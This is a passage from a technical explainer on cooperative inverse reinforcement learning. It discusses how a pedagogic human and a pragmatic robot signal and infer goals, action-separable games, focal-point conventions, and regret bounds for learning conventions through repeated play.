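|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.87 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Argmax | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0, the robot ignores what H does, so an H who wants B gains nothing by signalling. At high β, the robot's reply almost never changes. An intermediate β works best, as in the grid experiment, although here it is H who has a model of R.

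A perfectly rational H would act on even a tiny gain, but a noisy one might not. Suppose the literal robot has β = 1, and the pedagogic H also chooses by softmax. After seeing a block at the side, the pragmatic robot's belief in A rises from 20% to 31% if H's β is 1, 53% if it is 3, 71% if it is 5 and 95% if it is 10. R makes the right reply only if H's β is above about 2.7.

H has to be much more rational to signal a goal that R considers unlikely. If R starts with a 1% belief in A, seeing a block at the side barely changes the literal robot's reply, and an H who wants B gains only about 0.017 by choosing the top. The pragmatic robot then follows her signal only if her β is at least about 270. The guarantee that she can correct the robot from any starting belief therefore depends on her being almost perfectly rational.

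The block game needs softmax only when b is 1/3 or less. When b is larger, even an argmax robot replies to a side block with another side block, and H gains 2 by choosing the right signal under either goal. H could also break the tie without softmax by choosing the action that most increases the literal robot's belief in her goal, which would again be the side for A and the top for B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac likewise note that other algorithms may reach the same solution.

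### When one round of reasoning is enough

The chain of models stops after the pragmatic robot because further rounds can't improve the result in action-separable games, where each goal has its own best actions and the human can signal the goal without losing reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the pedagogic H and the pragmatic R are an optimal pair for the whole of such a game, whatever its length, in the limit as both become perfectly rational.

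The proof compares this pair with one in which R already knows θ. No pair without that knowledge can earn more reward, since R could always ignore θ. In an action-separable game, R identifies the goal after one action, and that action loses no reward, so this pair earns the maximum for every goal. Neither player can then increase the total reward by changing policy, so each policy is a best response to the other.

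In the block game, the pair scores 2 under both goals, the most that two blocks can score. But this game has only two goals and two relevant actions. If a third shape needed both new blocks on top, at least two of the three goals would share a best action. In general, a game can't be action-separable if it has more goals than H has actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work games in which an action narrows down the goals without identifying one.

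The requirement that H lose no immediate reward by signalling excludes some games that one round of reasoning would solve. Suppose θ in the office-supplies game is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.49 or 0.8. The pedagogic H makes two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips respectively, so R can always identify θ. No pair of policies does better. But at θ = 0.49 she gives up 0.02 of reward on her own turn to signal, so the game isn't action-separable, and the algorithm would reject it.

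### Agreeing on what an action means

Some games have several equally good ways to match actions with goals. In the earlier button game from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, the red button can mean the red object or the blue one. Either convention works if both players follow it, but if H follows one and R follows the other, R always fetches the wrong object.

The number of conventions grows quickly. There are 120 ways to match five buttons to five objects. If H and R each pick a matching at random, they agree on one button on average, so R fetches the right object 20% of the time, the same as if it ignored the buttons and guessed.

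Neither argmax nor softmax can choose between these conventions, because they all earn the same reward. One round of pedagogic reasoning doesn't help. The buttons do nothing by themselves, so a literal H presses them at random, and a literal R learns nothing from a press. R therefore responds the same way to both buttons, even under softmax, so a pedagogic H has no reason to prefer one button to the other.

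The block game avoids this problem because the actions also affect the score. If H and R reversed the convention, an H who wants A would have to place her block on top, where it is wrong, and the pair could score at most 0, which is less than they earn with the sensible convention.

When rewards don't favour one convention, people often settle on one that stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such solutions focal points. Two people who have to meet without arranging a time might both choose noon. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac interpret the literal human's behaviour in their method as the focal point that resolves the ambiguity. For the buttons, the focal point is the matching colours, but the game's rewards don't involve colour. A designer would have to learn from people that red usually means red, and build that into R.

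In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left for future work the problem of how two independent players come to share a convention. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* cites evidence that people are good at finding such conventions with each other, but presents the question of how to choose among them as open.

### Learning a convention by repeated play

H and R could also reach a convention through experience. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated game in which H sees a preference θ in each round and acts, an assistant sees her action and replies, and both then see the reward. The assistant can learn from this reward, which R can't do in the original CIRL game, so it doesn't need a model of how H chooses. It sees the reward only for the reply it gave.

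A convention consists of a rule that gives H an action for each preference and a rule that gives the assistant a reply to each action. With N preferences, M_H human actions and M_A replies, the number of possible conventions is

M_H^N · M_A^M_H

With five of each, this is about 9.8 million. The players' "assistance regret" is the difference between what they earn over T rounds and what the best fixed convention would have earned in the same rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also use a weaker target, a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best convention's reward. They prove three main results:

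- There are efficient algorithms for H and the assistant whose shortfall from the 63% target grows no faster than about T^(3/4).
- If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets H describe a new reply rule through a sequence of actions, the shortfall grows no faster than about √T.
- No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction than 1 − 1/e with a shortfall that grows more slowly than T, unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

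In the first two cases, the average shortfall per round tends to zero. To halve the bound on this average, the players need about 16 times as many rounds without the code, but only four times as many with it.

The algorithms are efficient because they search only over the assistant's rules. Once the assistant's replies are fixed, H's best action for each preference is easy to find by argmax. We can represent the assistant's rule as a set of action-reply pairs, with one reply for each of H's actions. For a given preference, the set is worth as much as its best pair, so adding a pair helps less when the set already contains a good one. This property of diminishing returns, called submodularity, makes it possible to find a rule that earns at least 63% of the maximum without checking every rule.

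The players also have to coordinate on a convention. H runs an algorithm that chooses rules for both players, and she follows her own half and rarely changes it. The assistant separately learns which reply works best after each of her actions, and adapts when she changes. In the two-button game, if H decides that red means red and never changes her mind, an assistant that switches replies after a failure will make at most two mistakes.

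The general bounds are much weaker than this. For two buttons and two objects, the T^(3/4) bound guarantees nothing until the players have completed more than 200 million rounds, if we take its unstated constant to be 1. The bound covers any sequence of preferences that doesn't depend on how the players behave, so it has to allow for much harder cases. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that its dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

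They also show that learning has fundamental limits if the preferences can change in response to play. Their guarantees require H to follow the prescribed algorithm, which few people would do, and the game restarts in each round. They leave open how to learn over a long interaction in which θ stays fixed, as in the original CIRL game.
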